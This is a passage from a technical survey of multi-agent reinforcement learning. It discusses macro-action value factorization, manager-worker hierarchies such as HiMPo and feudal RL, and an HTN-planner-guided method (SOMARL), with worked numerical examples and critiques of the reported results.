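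Marchesini, Xiao and Amato's asynchronous value factorization (AVF) was the first to turn this condition into a family of algorithms. *ToMacVF* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes AVF as training mixing networks from the synchronous methods on joint buffer records, which close whenever any agent finishes a macro-action. AVF's theory also includes a version of the condition for advantages, which QPLEX-style mixers need, and a proof that the two versions are equivalent. An improved mixer can replace the old one without any change to the macro-actions, and each robot needs only its own network while it works. Amato's overview lists a 2026 conference paper by Marchesini, Lin, Donti and Amato that applies AVF to teams of robots.

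### What joint records leave out

Zhang and Zhang's own method, temporal macro-action value factorization (ToMacVF), starts from three objections to the joint buffer.

Their first objection is that a macro-action that has just begun and one that is nearly done look identical in the records. Suppose agent 1 carries out a ten-step delivery that earns 10 on the last step, while agent 2 repeatedly chooses to wait for one step. The joint buffer holds ten rows with the same pair of macro-actions. With γ = 0.9, the pair is worth 0.9⁹ × 10 = 3.9 at the start and 10 when one step remains. If the network gets the same inputs in both cases, it can only learn some number in between. A mixer that also receives the state can correct part of this error, but the agents discard the mixer after training.

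The records also contain stale observations, because the joint buffer copies an agent's previous macro-observation into every row until the agent's macro-action ends. In Zhang and Zhang's example, agent 2's macro-action is still running at steps 4 and 5, so the buffer lists the agent's observation from step 3 both times.

Their third objection is that reward is lost. In the earlier timeline with rewards of 0, 5 and 1, the record that closes when agent 1 finishes contains only the 1. This is less serious for a factored Q-value than for the naive critic, because the joint Q-value is also trained on the record that closed at step 2, while agent 1's macro-action was running. The target for that record is 5 plus the estimated value of what follows, which includes the 1, so the value of the pair that started at step 1 includes the whole 6. The mixer may still divide the 6 badly between the two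 agents.

*Agent-Centric Actor-Critic for Asynchronous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* supports the broader complaint from outside the factorization literature. It says that padding the gaps in joint histories can misalign the agents' experiences and create spurious correlations. Its method processes each agent's history separately, then combines the results in a centralized critic.

### Segments, clocks and two losses

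ToMacVF gives each agent its own buffer, divided into segments that each cover one complete macro-action. Every row in a segment records the state, all agents' current observations and macro-actions, and the team's reward for that step. The last row also records the total reward over the macro-action. These totals match those in the separate buffer from the 2020 work, but ToMacVF also learns from the rows in the middle of a macro-action, which squeezing deletes.

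To distinguish early rows from late ones, Zhang and Zhang attach two times to each macro-action: the time since the episode began and the time since the macro-action began. They encode each as a list of sine and cosine values, a common way to give a neural network a position in a sequence. The network has to infer the time remaining from the observations, because a robot three steps into a trip could be almost there or have seven steps to go.

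To-Mac-IGM extends the Mac-IGM consistency condition by making the values also depend on how long each macro-action has been running, with the elapsed time set to zero for an agent that is choosing a macro-action. Zhang and Zhang prove that the class of functions satisfying To-Mac-IGM strictly contains the classes for Mac-IGM and ordinary IGM. They argue that every primitive action is also a macro-action and that elapsed time is an additional input. This shows that the new condition covers more kinds of problem, not that it produces better values on the same problem. The proof also assumes that each agent's macro-actions include all of its primitive actions, but Box Pushing leaves out "move forward".

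The mixer is the same as QMIX's, except that its non-negative weights come from two attention layers, which learn which parts of their input to weigh most heavily. The first covers each agent's past, and the second is applied across agents to estimate how much each one depends on the others, dropping links below a threshold. The weights, and therefore the division of credit, can reflect which teammates matter to an agent at that moment.

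Training uses two losses. The per-step loss compares the team's value at one step with that step's reward plus the discounted value at the next step. The per-macro-action loss, applied when an agent finishes, uses the semi-Markov backup over its whole macro-action. For agent 1 in the timeline, with γ = 0.9 and an invented value of 20 for whatever comes next, the second target is

0 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 1 + 0.729 × 20 = 19.89

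The per-step targets, worked backwards, are 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, then 5 + 0.9 × 19 = 22.1, then 0 + 0.9 × 22.1 = 19.89. Both losses have the same target for the starting choice when the estimates are right, but the per-step loss needs three rounds of updates to carry the 20 back to the start, while the per-macro-action loss needs one. But the per-macro-action target includes the effect of agent 2's choice at step 3, so an exploratory mistake there makes agent 1's starting choice look worse than it was. The per-step target avoids this by using the best available choice for agent 2 at that point.

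### How well ToMacVF did

Zhang and Zhang tested ToMacVF on five sizes of Box Pushing, the three Overcooked maps and five versions of Warehouse Tool Delivery, with 20 runs per method. They report that it performed best throughout, and that it learned faster and more stably than alternatives including Mac-CAC, Mac-IAICC, the naive critic and AVF. They present the results as learning curves, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain. They left two older Q-learning methods out of the warehouse comparison because earlier studies had found them weak there.

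Zhang and Zhang report that two baselines, Mac-IAICC and the naive critic, do well in Overcooked and the warehouse but degrade on large Box Pushing grids. Xiao and colleagues had earlier found Mac-IAICC well ahead of the naive critic in busy warehouses and on large grids. Zhang and Zhang also use different Box Pushing rewards, with 100 for the big box, 10 for a small one and a penalty of 10 for a mistake, which favor cooperation less than the rewards in the 2022 work. By the same rough calculation as before, trying for the big box is worthwhile only if the teammate joins in more than 18% of the time, up from about 10%.

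Zhang and Zhang, whose method competes with AVF, report that AVF's returns are poor and highly variable in Overcooked and the warehouse and collapse to zero in Box Pushing, which they blame on its coarse credit assignment. A return of zero is surprisingly low. A robot can push a small box to the goal alone for 10 points, and a mixer with non-negative weights can represent that value because it doesn't depend on the teammate. The reward also arrives on the last step of the push, so it stays in the last joint record. Failed exploration or poorly chosen training settings could explain why the agents didn't at least learn to push small boxes, but neither QMIX's known limitation nor the lost reward does.

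Training settings matter a lot in this task. ToMacVF's learning rate was 0.0005 on the 12×12 grid and 0.005 on the 14×14 grid. Zhang and Zhang state that they selected the best final performance for each method, so AVF should have had some tuning too.

Box Pushing seems hard for factorization even without macro-actions. In earlier experiments by Marchesini and colleagues (2024), where all agents choose at every step, existing factorization methods failed in Box Pushing, but their own DuelMIX did well. DuelMIX trains separate estimates for how good an agent's situation is and how good each action is, whereas QPLEX derives both from a single estimate. No macro-actions overlapped in those experiments, so the joint buffer can't be the cause of every factorization failure in Box Pushing.

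Zhang and Zhang ran their ablations on only one Overcooked map and one warehouse version. Replacing the segmented buffer with the joint buffer made learning slower and final performance worse, and so did replacing the attention layers with QMIX's original weights. The variant with both changes is close to AVF with a QMIX mixer, and running it in Box Pushing would have shown whether the joint buffer causes the collapse. No variant removes only the clocks or only one of the two losses, so their separate contributions are unknown.

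Zhang and Zhang also tried other mixers in ToMacVF on Overcooked. QMIX did well on every map, while QTRAN and QPLEX did poorly on some maps and varied widely between runs, which is surprising because they are more flexible. One possible reason is the gap described above. The guarantee for QTRAN and QPLEX covers only the best joint choice, but an agent often has to choose while a teammate is in the middle of a macro-action. QMIX's rigid ranking is a handicap in the pushing game but still works when teammates can't switch macro-actions. Zhang and Zhang did not test this explanation and conclude only that the choice of mixer matters.

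### Credit without a mixer, or with a different one

*Asynchronous Credit Assignment Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) changes the model instead of the buffer, adding virtual agents to the Dec-POMDP to handle decisions made at different times. The revised version, *Asynchronous Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calls this mechanism a virtual synchrony proxy. It explains that asynchrony makes credit harder to assign because it creates conditional dependencies between actions. A robot that chooses at step 5 may be reacting to an errand that its teammate began at step 2, so neither robot's contribution is independent of the other's. Both versions use a mixer that multiplies agents' values together, so the gain from one agent's better choice depends on how well the other agent is doing, which would not be true if the values were summed.

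Some researchers use much simpler credit assignment for teams of language models. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) trains small language models to choose macro-actions asynchronously, and a conventional planner turns each one into primitive actions. The training builds on a rule without a critic, because a centralized critic is unstable and computationally demanding with models of this size. The team attempts the task several times, and the algorithm subtracts the average return from each attempt's return and divides the result by the standard deviation. If four attempts earn 6, 10, 10 and 14, the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2.83, so the last attempt has an advantage of 4 / 2.83 = 1.41. Every agent's update for that attempt uses 1.41, even if the agent stood idle throughout.

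This rule avoids the problems with joint records because it never divides an attempt into macro-actions. It relies on averaging over many attempts, where useful choices should appear more often in the good ones. With more agents and longer tasks, one agent's choices account for less of the difference between a good attempt and a bad one, so the rule probably needs many more attempts to identify the useful choices.

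## Managers that set goals and workers that act step by step

In most of the systems above, each agent picks its own macro-actions and carries them out. When the manager and the workers are separate agents, the designer has to decide whether a worker's reward should depend on the team's result, on how well the worker follows the manager's goals, or on both.

The arrangement dates from the early 1990s, when Dayan and Hinton, in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, divided a maze into ever smaller regions and put a manager in charge of each. A manager ordered the one below it to move in a certain direction or to search within its region. Under their rule of "reward hiding", a manager rewards obedience even if its order was a mistake, and gives no reward for a good result reached by disobeying. Low-level managers can therefore become competent before the system has ever reached the final goal. On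 a 32×32 maze, the system learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning at first and much faster later. Its main inefficiency is that each sub-manager must learn to carry out every possible order, including useless ones.

*Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) gave one manager many simultaneous workers. In its main task, a "speaker" that cannot move sees which landmark each "listener" should reach, and the listeners do not know their own targets. The speaker is the manager and learns from the task reward. Each listener's reward depends only on its distance from the landmark the speaker named. With ten listeners and six landmarks, the team's final reward was −8.96, against −19.80 for MADDPG, a method whose critics see every agent's information during training. Listeners that went to the middle of the landmarks would have scored −18.95.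 With one listener and three landmarks, the two methods tied.

Ahilan and Dayan had to write the list of goals and the reward for each one by hand. *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzi, Alippi and Cini, 2025) presents HiMPo, a method that does not need handwritten goals or goal rewards.

### Three layers and three time scales

HiMPo arranges the team as a graph, with the agents that act in the world as workers at the bottom, sub-managers above them, and a single manager at the top. The manager and sub-managers are computations, not extra robots. In one experiment, up to seven robots explore an area divided into four quadrants, each with its own sub-manager. A robot that crosses into another quadrant switches to that quadrant's sub-manager.

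Workers act at every step. A sub-manager's goal lasts d steps, and the manager's goal lasts K times as long. In the exploration experiment d = 5 and K = 2, so the manager sends new goals every ten steps. When all three layers are due to decide, the process runs up the graph and then down again:

1. Each worker encodes its observation as a list of numbers and exchanges messages with nearby workers.
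2. Each sub-manager adds up its workers' encodings and exchanges messages with the other sub-managers. The manager combines the results.
3. The manager sends a goal to each sub-manager.
4. Each sub-manager uses that goal, and what it has received about each worker, to send every worker its own goal.
5. Each worker picks an action using its goal, its observation and its neighbors' messages.

A goal is a list of 64 numbers with no preset meaning such as "go north". Its meaning comes from what the workers learn to do in response to it.

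To the manager, each goal is a macro-action that can start in any state and always ends after a fixed time. All goals in a layer end together, so HiMPo avoids the problem of overlapping macro-actions. But a sub-manager can't replace a goal early or extend a useful one. Marzi and colleagues leave asynchronous goals to future work.

The team must also communicate during execution, because the manager needs information from every worker. Amato points out that earlier manager-worker methods lack decentralized execution for the same reason.

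### Turning the manager's advantage into a worker's reward

HiMPo assumes that each worker receives its own reward from the environment, unlike a Dec-POMDP, where the team shares one reward. The scheme starts with the manager and works down the hierarchy.

For each goal it sends to a sub-manager, the manager receives R, the average over that sub-manager's workers of everything they earned while the goal lasted. Averaging keeps a large group from looking better than a small one just because it has more members. The manager's advantage measures how far the outcome beat its critic's forecast:

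A_m = R + γ V_m(after) − V_m(before)

A sub-manager's reward for a goal it sends to worker w is

r_s = A_m / K + (what w earned from the environment during the goal's d steps)

The division by K spreads the manager's advantage over the K rounds of goals that the sub-manager sent in that time. The second term distinguishes one worker's goal from another's. The sub-manager's own advantage, A_s, follows from r_s in the same way, and the worker's reward at each step is

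r_w = A_s / d

The worker doesn't receive its environment reward directly.

To see why an advantage is a sensible reward for the layer below, suppose the manager sends three goals in a row and ignore discounting. The goals earn R₁, R₂ and R₃, the forecasts before each goal are V₀, V₁ and V₂, and nothing follows the third. The three advantages add up to

(R₁ + V₁ − V₀) + (R₂ + V₂ − V₁) + (R₃ − V₂) = R₁ + R₂ + R₃ − V₀

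When these advantages are summed, the intermediate forecasts cancel, leaving the total reward minus the first forecast, V₀. Because V₀ was fixed before the lower layer acted, a lower layer that maximizes this sum also maximizes the total reward. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2019) used this argument for a single agent with two layers. Its method learned to steer simulated ants and swimmers through mazes in which a learner without a hierarchy almost never succeeded.

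For a worked example with invented numbers, take K = 2 and d = 5, ignore discounting, and suppose one sub-manager has two workers. Over ten steps, worker 1 earns 10 and worker 2 earns 2, so R = 6. The manager's forecast was 20 before the goal and is 18 after it, which gives A_m = 6 + 18 − 20 = 4. Each round of the sub-manager's goals gets half of that. For the first five steps:

| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 |
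|---|---|---|
| Earned from the environment | 4 | 2 |
| Share of the manager's advantage | 2 | 2 |
| Sub-manager's reward for the goal | 6 | 4 |
| Sub-manager's forecast, before → after | 15 → 13 | 15 → 10 |
| Sub-manager's advantage | 4 | −1 |
| Worker's reward per step | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Worker 2 earned points but still gets a negative reward, because it ended in a worse position than the sub-manager's critic had predicted. Similarly, a worker that earns nothing for five steps gets a positive reward if it ends in a much better position.

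### What the alignment argument requires

Marzi and colleagues prove that maximizing each layer's own reward also maximizes the workers' return from the environment. The sub-manager's reward counts the environment reward twice, once through the manager's advantage and once directly, but this does not change which behavior is best. The proofs depend on several conditions that hold only partly in practice.

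The proofs assume that only one layer changes at a time, but HiMPo trains all the layers together to use less experience. Li and colleagues take the same shortcut and report that it did no harm in their experiments and was about twice as fast as training the layers in turn.

Marzi and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99 at every layer, but the layers apply it at different intervals. If goals last five steps, the manager discounts a reward 100 steps away 20 times, to 82% of its original value, while a worker discounts it 100 times, to 37%. Because the discount factors are close to 1 and goals are fairly short, the layers' objectives are similar but not identical, and they differ more in long episodes.

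The proofs assume that the workers are identical and therefore have the same expected return, so any worker's expected return equals the group's average. This would not hold for a team of drones and trucks, and Marzi and colleagues list mixed teams as future work.

HiMPo's proofs assume that the advantage is accurate, but the algorithm estimates it with a critic that is still learning. HAVEN, an earlier team method, also rewards the lower layer with the upper layer's advantage. Amato notes that HAVEN computes this advantage from the true state, which biases it when agents see only part of the world. HiMPo avoids this bias because its critics use the information that the workers send up.

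The update also doesn't fully match the objective. In HiMPo's two-layer version, where all workers report directly to the manager, a worker's signal reflects only its own reward. If its action helps nine teammates, the update counts the benefit to the worker and ignores the benefit to the others. The algorithm can therefore undervalue actions that help teammates, even though identical agents that share one policy have the same interests on average.

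### Foraging, exploration and StarCraft

The foraging task tests whether agents learn to be generous. Ten agents look for food on a grid. Eating an item gives an agent an immediate reward. Carrying it to a landmark in the middle gives no reward but lengthens the episode, so everyone has more time to eat. An episode starts with 100 steps and can reach 500. Level 2 items need at least two agents, and delivering one adds 20 steps. Marzi and colleagues used the two-layer version, with new goals every five steps.

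The comparison included independent learners, learners with a centralized critic, a message-passing method without a hierarchy, and two methods that process messages hierarchically but train a single policy on the environment reward. All of these did well on the easy 9×9 map. On the hard 15×15 map, they all learned to eat whatever they found, and only HiMPo learned to deliver.

In the exploration task, three, five or seven robots earn a reward each time one of them visits a new cell, and some cells are worth more than others. HiMPo's lead grew with the number of robots, and training was unstable for the two other hierarchical methods.

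Marzi and colleagues also kept HiMPo's structure and changed only the workers' reward. The table gives the average return over eight runs for foraging and six for exploration.

| Worker's reward | Foraging: easy | Medium | Hard | Exploration: 3 robots | 5 robots | 7 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the layer above (HiMPo) | 1,467 | 1,221 | 1,168 | 66 | 102 | 121 |
| Advantage plus environment reward | 1,682 | 768 | 381 | 68 | 91 | 117 |
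| Environment reward only | 565 | 446 | 375 | 73 | 103 | 117 |

The advantage made a large difference in foraging, but in exploration Marzi and colleagues report only faster learning, with almost no change in the final result. This fits the timing of rewards in the two tasks. Visiting a new cell is rewarded immediately, so the robot needs little help learning which actions earned the reward. A delivery is rewarded much later, if at all. For example, a worker that delivers an item earns 0, but the manager's forecast might rise from 30 to 42 because the episode is now longer. The advantage is then 12, so the worker gets 2.4 at each of the five steps. Eating an item worth 2 without changing the forecast would give it 0.4 per step. The mismatch in discounting may even help here, since the manager's forecast covers a longer horizon than the workers' and the advantage passes that information to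 them.

In exploration, removing each worker's own reward from the sub-managers' reward roughly halved the return, to 33, 52 and 67 for the three team sizes. Without that term, a sub-manager's reward doesn't indicate which of its goals worked. With seven robots, the full method returned 121, compared with 96 without sub-managers and 82 when each robot's sub-manager was fixed at the start of an episode. The sub-managers helped only when the graph changed as the robots moved.

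HiMPo did less well in SMACv2, a StarCraft benchmark where two teams fight. Independent learners and learners with a centralized critic won most often, although HiMPo was the best of the message-passing methods. Marzi and colleagues had not tuned the settings for this benchmark, and its observations already include information about allies, so messages add little. More basically, all agents in SMACv2 receive the same reward, so the term that distinguishes one worker's goal from another's is the same for everyone, and the manager has to infer who contributed. HiMPo passes credit between layers well, but it relies on the environment to divide credit among agents.

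### Rewarding obedience

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air-Ground Delivery in Urban System* (Lei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler reward in a system that assigns delivery orders to drones and ground carriers. For each order, the manager chooses between the drone fleet and the carrier fleet. A worker agent for each fleet then scores every feasible pairing of an order with a vehicle, and the system repeatedly picks the pairing with the highest score. Both layers decide at every dispatching step, so the hierarchy divides a large choice into two smaller ones without giving the manager a longer time scale.

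The manager learns from a shared reward that counts orders matched, picked up and delivered. A worker's reward is

r_w = r_shared + β r_obey

where r_obey is positive if the manager preferred drones for an order and the order went to a drone. If the worker does not follow the manager's preference, r_obey is a penalty. The weight β sets how much obedience counts.

With 50 vehicles, the system delivered an average of 39 orders in a simulation based on Shanghai data and 88 in one based on Chengdu data, compared with 31 and 71 for the best alternatives. It took less than a second to decide, while every alternative took more than six seconds. Without the manager, decision time in Shanghai rose from 0.35 to 22.1 seconds. Removing the obedience bonus also lowered performance noticeably, though Lei and colleagues show this only in a chart. They did not compare the bonus with an advantage-based reward.

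The bonus can teach a worker to follow a bad goal. Suppose the manager prefers a drone for some order, but the drone would be more useful for the next one. Over the following steps, using the drone now leads to a shared reward of 8 and using a carrier leads to 9. If r_obey is 1 for obeying and −1 for disobeying, and β = 1, the worker gets 8 + 1 = 9 for obeying and 9 − 1 = 8 for using the carrier, which is better for the team. With these values of r_obey, the worker gets more for obeying whenever it lowers the shared reward by less than 2β. HiMPo's reward has no such term, so a worker that ignored a poor goal and reached a better position would get a higher reward.

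An obedient worker, however, lets the manager learn what its choices lead to. If the manager chooses "drone" and the worker sends the order by carrier instead, the manager sees a good result and learns to choose "drone" again. Dayan and Hinton dealt with this by letting a manager learn from a move only if the levels below had done as they were told. The mixed reward keeps part of this benefit, and how much depends on β. If β is too small, the worker overrides the manager, and if it is too large, the worker ignores whether the order is delivered.

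An advantage-based reward has the opposite weakness, because it does not require workers to respond to their goals. Workers could learn to ignore goals that carry little useful information, and the manager would then be learning from results it had not influenced.

### Why layers that learn together unsettle each other

A manager's estimates go out of date while its worker is still learning, as the dispatcher's did while driver 2 still got lost. *S3* (2026) points out that the worker's learning problem also keeps changing, because the manager keeps changing which goals it sets. Early on, the manager tends to undervalue goals that are difficult for an untrained worker, and Ahilan and Dayan warn that it may abandon those goals before the worker has had time to learn.

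An advantage-based reward can also change while the worker's behavior stays the same. In the worked example, worker 1 received 0.8 per step. If the sub-manager's critic later raises its forecast for the same starting position from 15 to 18, the same behavior earns only 0.2 per step. *Reinforcement Networks* (2025) identifies teammates' changing policies as a source of instability in addition to the one between layers.

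One remedy is to train the workers first. Ahilan and Dayan had the speaker issue random goals, without learning, for the first tenth of training while the listeners practiced reaching them. They also made the speaker keep each goal for eight steps in a 25-step episode, because a listener can't reach a landmark if its target changes at every step. Both measures helped, but holding goals mattered more. When the speaker could change its message at every step, the method did no better than MADDPG, and repeating each message just once improved it greatly. Li and colleagues also start with pre-trained skills, partly to make the manager's early advantage estimates meaningful.

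The extreme version of this approach freezes the lower layer, as in systems with macro-actions written in advance. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026), the lower layer has no learnable parts, so a given goal in a given state always leads to the same distribution of outcomes.

Another remedy is to make the manager learn more slowly. *CHMAS* (2026) updates its upper layer only after several episodes of lower-level learning, and with a shrinking step size, so the lower layer has time to adapt to one set of goals before they change. Holding a goal for many time steps, by contrast, slows the manager's decisions but not its learning.

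Relabeling corrects records in a replay buffer that are outdated because the worker has since improved. Suppose the manager ordered a robot to go five meters east, and the untrained robot stumbled one meter. A manager trained on this record would learn that the order achieves little, although the robot would now go the full five meters. In *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) keep the recorded actions and rewards but replace the goal with one that makes the current worker most likely to take those actions, which here might be "one meter east". They choose it from ten candidates: the original goal, the change that actually occurred, and eight random goals near that change.

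Researchers still use relabeling, for example in *Hierarchical Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Autonomous Maze Navigation of Mobile Robots* (2025). *S3* objects that relabeling only makes the worker look stationary to the manager, without making the worker's behavior any more stable. Relabeling also doesn't help the worker, whose goals keep changing.

HiMPo needs relabeling less than Lei and colleagues' system does, because HiMPo learns only from recent episodes, while their system trains the manager and the workers at the same time from one replay buffer.

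### Roles and skills that agents choose for themselves

Around 2020, several methods gave agents something like a goal without a separate manager. Amato's overview describes three that build on QMIX. In ROMA, each agent computes a role from its observation, and the role sets the parameters of the agent's value network. Extra training terms encourage roles that are recognizable from behavior and different from one another. RODE groups actions by their effects, and each agent picks a group every few steps and chooses only among the actions in it. In hierarchical skill discovery (HSD), each agent picks a skill that has no meaning at first. Its reward for individual actions combines the team's reward with a bonus that depends on how accurately another network predicts the skill from the agent's behavior.

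HSD's bonus resembles an obedience bonus, but it rewards agents for being recognizable rather than for doing what they were asked. A skill can be distinctive and still useless, so the team's reward has to remain part of the mixture. Amato also notes that roles, unlike macro-actions, don't change the timing of agents' decisions. Every agent still acts at every step, so roles narrow the search for good behavior without necessarily shortening long tasks.

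## A task-network planner that directs a learning team

A manager that is still learning which goals to set keeps changing the problem its workers face. An automated planner partly avoids this because it can work out a sequence of goals from a task description before the agents act. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning for Facilitating Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) replace the learning manager with an HTN planner. They believe their system, SOMARL (Symbolic Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning), is the first to combine an HTN planner with subgoal-based multi-agent learning. Like SOMARL, Cooperative HRL started from a hierarchy written by a person, but its robots had to learn which subtask to choose at the root. In SOMARL the planner makes that choice, and the agents learn how to carry it out.

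### A lever, a treasure and a trap

FindTreasure, one of the two test environments, is a grid with two rooms and a channel between them. Both agents start in the lower room, and the treasure is in the upper one. An agent can get through the channel only if its teammate is at a lever. When either agent reaches the treasure, each receives a reward of 100 and the episode ends. The episode also ends if one agent steps onto a trap while the other is at the lever, and each then receives 3. Hitting an obstacle carries a penalty of 0.1. The agents can move in four directions or wait, and they observe both agents' positions.

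The trap is tempting because it is much easier to reach. If we ignore discounting, walking past it gives a higher expected reward only if the team then reaches the treasure with a probability above 3/100, or 3%. Untrained agents reach it far less often. Suppose the passage takes five steps and the agent at the lever stays there only by choosing "wait". An agent that picks at random among its five actions will wait five times in a row with probability 1/5⁵ = 1/3,125, or about 0.03%.

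Some methods find subgoals in records of the agents' past episodes. Mu and colleagues point out that this fails if every episode ends in the trap, because the treasure then never appears in the records. They have a person supply the subgoals instead.

### From a tree of milestones to methods and options

The designer lists the situations the team has to pass through and arranges them in a tree, with the goal at the root and the starting position at the leaves. A simple tree for FindTreasure has two milestones in between. First both agents are in the lower room, and then one agent is in the channel while the other is at the lever. Either agent can hold the lever, so the second milestone becomes two nodes, r1 and r2, one for each way of assigning the agents.

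SOMARL then uses the same tree twice:

| Part of the tree | What it becomes for the planner | What it becomes for the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Node | A compound task: bring about this situation | The condition that starts or ends an option |
| Edge between two nodes | A method with exactly one subtask | An option, with a policy that the agents learn |

These methods work backwards from the goal. To reach the treasure, the team must first get r1 into the channel with r2 at the lever, and before that, it must get both agents into the lower room. In the parcel example, the three legs together completed the delivery, but here the single subtask takes the team only to the previous milestone, and the option on that edge must cover the rest.

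Mu and colleagues call these symbolic options, because facts such as "r2 is at the lever" determine when they start and end. The idea comes from work on single agents. In *Creativity of AI*, Zhuo, Deng and colleagues (2021) developed SORL, an algorithm that creates symbolic options as it explores. They assume a function that converts a raw state, such as a screen image, into a short list of facts. Whenever the facts change, SORL records the change as a new action for its planner and attaches an option to it.

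One option can serve several of these actions. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to fetch a key and carry it to a door. SORL used the same option for walking from the middle ladder to the right door with and without the key, so it needed only a little more practice once the player had the key. It reached 400, the highest score for the first room, in 0.7 million steps, while the two rival methods needed more than 1.5 million. SOMARL also uses options but does not discover them, because the designer's tree determines which ones exist.

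### One episode, step by step

1. At the start of the episode, an HTN planner called pyHIPOP+ searches for a plan, guided by a cost for each method. The plan is a path through the tree from the starting position to the goal.
2. A program called the meta-controller translates the path into a sequence of options and assigns the first one. In the 29th episode of one run, that option ended when r2 was at the lever and r1 was clear of the trap.
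3. Both agents act according to this option's policy. MAPPO trains it, using a critic that sees the whole team's information. MAPPO is a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far a single update can change a policy.
4. When the option's end condition holds, the meta-controller assigns the next option. In the same episode, this one moved r1 into the channel while r2 was at the lever. Three more options followed in the plan.
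5. The episode ends at the treasure, in the trap or at the step limit. The planner plans again at the start of the next episode, with updated costs.

Nothing in this loop replans partway through an episode. If the agents can't complete an option, they keep trying until the episode ends.

The intrinsic reward for each step is

r_i = r_e + φ − n·c, if the option is completed on this step

r_i = 0, otherwise

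where r_e is the reward from the environment, φ = 5 is a bonus for completing an option, c = 0.01, and n is 1 if r_e is negative and 0 if it isn't. The formula gives the following values in FindTreasure.

| What happens on this step | Environment's reward | Intrinsic reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agents complete an option | 0 | 5 |
| They complete an option, but one of them hits an obstacle | −0.1 | −0.1 + 5 − 0.01 = 4.89 |
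| They complete the last option by reaching the treasure | 100 | 105 |
| One of them steps into the trap before the option is complete | 3 | 0 |
| One of them hits an obstacle partway through | −0.1 | 0 |

The fourth row probably matters most. The agents learn from the intrinsic reward, so the trap now has no value to them. But the last row shows that a collision partway through an option also brings no penalty. Mu and colleagues say the penalty term constrains the agents' behavior, but it is 0.01 on the step that completes an option, where the bonus is 5.

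The intrinsic reward also goes back to the planner. The cost of a method m is

cost(m) = h(m) + (highest cost among its subtasks) − R(m)

where h(m) is an estimate based on the method itself, such as how many primitive tasks it contains, and R(m) is the total intrinsic reward that the matching option has earned in all episodes so far. Suppose a method starts with a cost of 10. If the agents complete its option once, with a collision on the last step, the cost falls to 10 − 4.89 = 5.11. The planner therefore comes to prefer methods that the agents can actually carry out, which it couldn't know from the tree.

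Credit thus passes between the layers in both directions, but SOMARL does little to divide it between the agents. Both act under the same option, and its completion bonus doesn't depend on which agent did the work, so most of that division is left to MAPPO's critic.

### Could the first working route shut out the others?

R(m) is a running total that never decreases, because completing an option always earns a positive amount and failing to complete one earns zero. In the example above, after three completions the cost is 10 − 3 × 4.89 = −4.67. Suppose a second route, with r1 at the lever, also starts with a cost of 10 but would take half as many moves. The tree doesn't include the number of moves, so nothing makes the planner try this route first. If the planner always returns the lowest-cost plan, it will never try the second route.

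The same argument applies to routes that don't work. If the first option on a route is easy and the second is impossible, the first option earns about 5 in every episode, so the whole route looks better and better even though the team never reaches the treasure.

This is an inference from the formula. Mu and colleagues show the plan from one episode of FindTreasure and one of MoveBox, but not how often plans changed during training. In FindTreasure the two agents have the same abilities, so settling on either as the lever-holder may do little harm. Settling early also lets the agents practice one set of options without the planner switching to another.

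SORL's planner instead values an action at the average environment reward it has brought, plus a bonus of c′(1 − success rate) while the agent is still exploring it. If c′ were 10, for example, an action that succeeds 20% of the time would get a bonus of 8, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would get a bonus of 1. The planner must also look for a plan with a higher total reward than the last plan earned. Replacing SOMARL's total with an average would not be enough to make its planner try the untried route, because that route would still have a cost of 10, compared with 5.11 for the familiar one. The planner would also need something like SORL's bonus.

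### FindTreasure and MoveBox results

In FindTreasure, SOMARL earned more reward sooner than the alternatives and ended with a higher success rate. G2ANet, a method that learns which agents need to interact, also did well but was the least stable.

MoveBox has a stronger trap. Two agents stand on either side of a box and must carry it together to the top of the map, which earns each of them 100. The trap is an area in the middle of the map that earns each of them 10 and ends the episode. As before, going on to the top is worthwhile only if the team succeeds more than 10% of the time. Mu and colleagues ran four versions of the task. The basic version has only the trap, and the other three add a key at different places near it, which earns each agent 5 and opens another path to the top.

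SOMARL was the only method that consistently reached the goal in all four versions. In the version with the key directly in front of the trap, the other methods learned to take the key and then step into the trap, which earned each agent a total of 15. For a while, some of them earned more than SOMARL this way. The three versions with keys share a single tree because the milestones are the same wherever the key is.

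Of the methods that SOMARL beat, h-MAPPO is the most informative comparison. It used the same subgoals as SOMARL and trained the agents' movements the same way, so good subgoals alone were not enough to match SOMARL. One plausible reason is that a manager that learns from experience can be drawn to the trap just as the agents are, whereas SOMARL's planner has the order of the milestones before training starts. Mu and colleagues don't say whether h-MAPPO also received that order. If it didn't, the tree may explain the difference better than the planner's search does.

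They present all of these results as curves, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain. Their only ablation removes the intrinsic reward, which made SOMARL explore much less effectively in FindTreasure. It doesn't isolate the effects of the penalty term or the planner's changing costs. *Hierarchical task network-enhanced multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025) addresses some of these limitations with a later version of the system. They compared it with 15 other algorithms on four tasks with sparse rewards and on a football match, and ran ablations of the planner and the intrinsic reward. They report a clear lead in the sparse-reward tasks and conclude that both components are essential.

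### Work that happens at the same time

Every SOMARL plan is a chain because each method has one subtask. The network therefore never contains two tasks that different agents could do in parallel, although the HTN formalism allows it. Each option also controls both agents, and the next one starts only when the whole situation matches the next milestone. This avoids macro-actions that end at different times, but a team with two separate errands would not benefit from the planner's ability to leave them unordered. The tree also grows with the team, because each assignment of agents to roles needs its own node. Two agents can fill the roles of lever-holder and passer in two ways, and ten agents in 90.

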